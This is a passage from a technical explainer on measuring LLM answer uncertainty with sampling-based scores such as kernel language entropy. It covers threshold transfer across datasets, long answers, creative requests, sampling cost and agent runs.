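| Kernel Language Entropy | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.173 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| Eccentricity | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.069 |

For the degree score, a threshold set on another trivia-style dataset worked as well as one set on TriviaQA itself. A threshold set on maths problems missed its target by 17 percentage points on average, and by 14 points for GPT-4o mini. Kernel entropy probably has a similar weakness because it also averages similarities, although embeddings may behave differently from the entailment model that the degree score uses.

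The test is also lenient because the share of wrong answers that a threshold catches doesn't depend on how common wrong answers are, while the error rate among accepted answers does. A threshold could therefore pass the test perfectly and still let through three times as many errors as the user planned for, as in the example with harder questions.

Thresholds in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) transferred better. The study set them on LongFact, a collection of questions that need long factual answers, and error rates stayed broadly near their targets on FactScore, a similar collection. Both results suggest that a threshold can still work on a new dataset if the task is much the same.

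*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) suggests resampling the labelled examples many times to see how much the threshold moves, and comparing new inputs with old ones using a statistical test such as the MMD. For a question-answering system, this comparison requires embedding the questions instead of the answers. The comparison needs no new labels, but it detects only a change in the questions, so the user still has to mark some new answers to find out whether the error rate has changed.

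### Altered prompts and long answers

Bakman and colleagues also changed the prompts. Adding three earlier questions and answers, or one or two typing errors, had little effect on how well most of the scores ranked answers. Telling the model to be confident and avoid hesitation worsened the rankings more. For GPT-4o mini, they used an automated search to find a prompt that made three of the scores less effective, including Kernel Language Entropy. Scores based on agreement between samples were still more robust than the others, which is encouraging for kernel entropy. However, this test measured only ranking. An instruction to sound certain might shift all the scores, so that a threshold chosen earlier no longer works even if the ranking stays the same.

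Long answers need a different procedure, because a single score can't show which of an answer's claims are false. Bakman and colleagues had a language model split each long answer into separate claims and tried three ways of scoring a claim. The best was to write a question that the claim answers, have the original model answer it, and score the uncertainty of the new answer. If the new answer disagreed with the claim, they gave the claim the highest possible uncertainty. Averaging over five questions per claim usually helped.

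The scores still worked less well than on short answers. In a related test by Kang and colleagues, the AUROC of Kernel Language Entropy with GPT-4o mini was 0.82 on TriviaQA and 0.68 on claims from biographies. The procedure also requires many samples. GPT-4o mini's biographies contained about 26 claims each, so checking one biography with five questions per claim and ten samples per question would require about 1,300 short answers.

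### Requests with many good outputs

As with the pictures of apples, varied outputs aren't a fault when the request is "write a poem" or "draw a dog". Such requests often have no right answer, so the user can't calibrate a threshold by checking which outputs are correct.

Mixing such requests with factual questions makes the flag much less useful. Suppose a system gets 800 factual questions, of which it answers 10% wrongly, and 200 creative requests, which it handles well. A threshold that flags 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones flags 120 factual answers, 40% of which are wrong. If it also flags all 200 creative responses, only 15% of the 320 flagged responses are wrong.

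The simplest remedy is to leave creative requests out. If a poem has to include a fact such as the year of the first moon landing, the system can extract the year from each sample and compare only the years. Separate thresholds make sense for types of request where answers normally vary but can still be wrong, such as summaries. For poems, a separate threshold would only identify prompts with unusually varied results.

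### Which output is the odd one out

Kernel entropy rates the samples as a group, so finding a bad one takes a score for each output. Chauhan and colleagues compared one graded answer with ten further samples. A user can also compare the samples with one another, and score output i as minus its average similarity to the rest:

uᵢ = −(1/(n − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ k(aᵢ, aⱼ).

For the answers A, A, A, B and C with exact matching, each A scores −0.50, and B and C score 0. The five scores average −0.30, which is the kernel entropy of the whole set.

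Bakman and colleagues tested a closely related score, the average similarity of one answer to all the samples, measured with an entailment model. With a threshold from GSM8K, it missed its targets on TriviaQA by an average of 14 points for Llama, compared with 17 for the degree score. Kang and colleagues describe another related score, semantic density, which uses a kernel to compare the answer with each sample. It requires the model's probabilities because it gives more weight to samples to which the model assigns higher probability.

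An unusual output can still be a good one. If a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%, the right answer gets the higher uncertainty score. Similarly, if a model draws 20% of its sevens with a crossbar and the kernel compares only that feature, the crossed sevens get higher uncertainty scores than the plain ones, though both are fine. With poems, every output may be far from all the others, so the scores are of little use for judging quality.

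### What ten samples cost

With ten samples in addition to the displayed answer, each request produces eleven outputs. The added computation depends mainly on whether the server can process the prompt once and reuse the result. The table shows the number of tokens the model has to process for a 500-token prompt.

| | Answer of 50 tokens | Reasoning and answer of 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One output | 550 | 2,500 |
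| Eleven outputs, prompt processed once | 1,050 | 22,500 |
| Eleven outputs, prompt processed each time | 6,050 | 27,500 |

Computation is roughly proportional to these counts, so generating ten extra outputs multiplies it by 2 to 11 for the short answer and by 9 to 11 for the long one. At an assumed $10 per million output tokens, the extra outputs cost half a cent for the short answer and 20 cents for the long one, not counting any charge for the prompt. The server can generate the outputs in parallel, so the wait need not be eleven times as long.

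Several scores can also be computed from the same samples and combined. Bakman and colleagues used 100 labelled answers to set the weights for a linear combination of all 19 scores in their study. It matched or beat the best single score for all four pairs of model and dataset, although some of the 19 scores need access to the model's internals.

A user with that access can avoid sampling. *SpanUQ* (2026) trains a small probe to rate the uncertainty of each stretch of text from the model's internal vectors. The probe adds less than 3% to the response time. For Qwen3-14B, coverage was about 80% at a tolerated error rate of 10%. Predictive kernel entropy is easier to justify when the model is closed or mistakes would be serious.

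### Agents and tasks with many steps

An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, for example by searching files, calling software tools and asking the user questions. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) argues for measuring the uncertainty of the whole run, and treats a single answer as a run with only one step.

In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out that reliable confidence at each step doesn't give reliable confidence in the whole run. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, each right 90% of the time, and always states 90% confidence. If errors are independent, all ten steps are right in 35% of runs. If errors always occur together, the figure is 90%, and if no run contains more than one error, it is 0%. In experiments with runs of up to 50 steps, Lin and colleagues found that agents' stated confidence didn't consistently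 beat a baseline that used only the step number.

One could compute kernel entropy by repeating the whole task and comparing the runs. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) tested similar scores with five models on four sets of tool-use tasks, such as handling airline bookings. They compared one run with three repeats. The table gives the AUROC of the best score in each family, averaged over models and tasks.

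| What the score uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Agreement on the actions taken | 0.71 |
| The model's judgment of its own run | 0.69 |
| Agreement on the outcome, judged by another model | 0.69 |
| Token probabilities | 0.63 |
| Agreement on the final message | 0.60 |

Picking the best member after seeing the results inflates the scores of families with several members. Outcome agreement had only one member, so its score of 0.69 is fairer. That score still dropped to 0.34 for GPT-4o mini on telecom tasks, where the agent failed 89% of the time and the judge was mostly comparing one failure with another.

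One of the better action scores divides the number of tools two runs share by the number used in at least one of them. This ratio, the Jaccard similarity, is a valid kernel, so averaging it over every pair of runs would give a predictive kernel entropy for agents, though nobody in these studies tested this.

Comparing samples at each step looks less promising. Liang, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *GRUET*, sampled alternative continuations at every step of coding tasks and averaged the scores over the run. Across nine models and five benchmarks, the degree score had an average AUROC of 0.55 and semantic entropy 0.58. One likely reason is that two different next steps can both be sensible, such as opening either of two relevant files first. Their method, which maps how the sampled lines of reasoning branch and merge and adds information from token probabilities, reached 0.75, so sampling at each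 step can work with a richer score. But it used 14 extra samples per step, or about 560 for a typical 40-step SWE-bench task.

Repeating a whole run three times roughly quadruples the computation, and the score is available only after all the runs finish. A cautious user could run the agent several times in an isolated copy of the system and apply the changes only if the runs agree. This is practical for editing code but much less practical for customer conversations, because a customer can't be asked to repeat the conversation.
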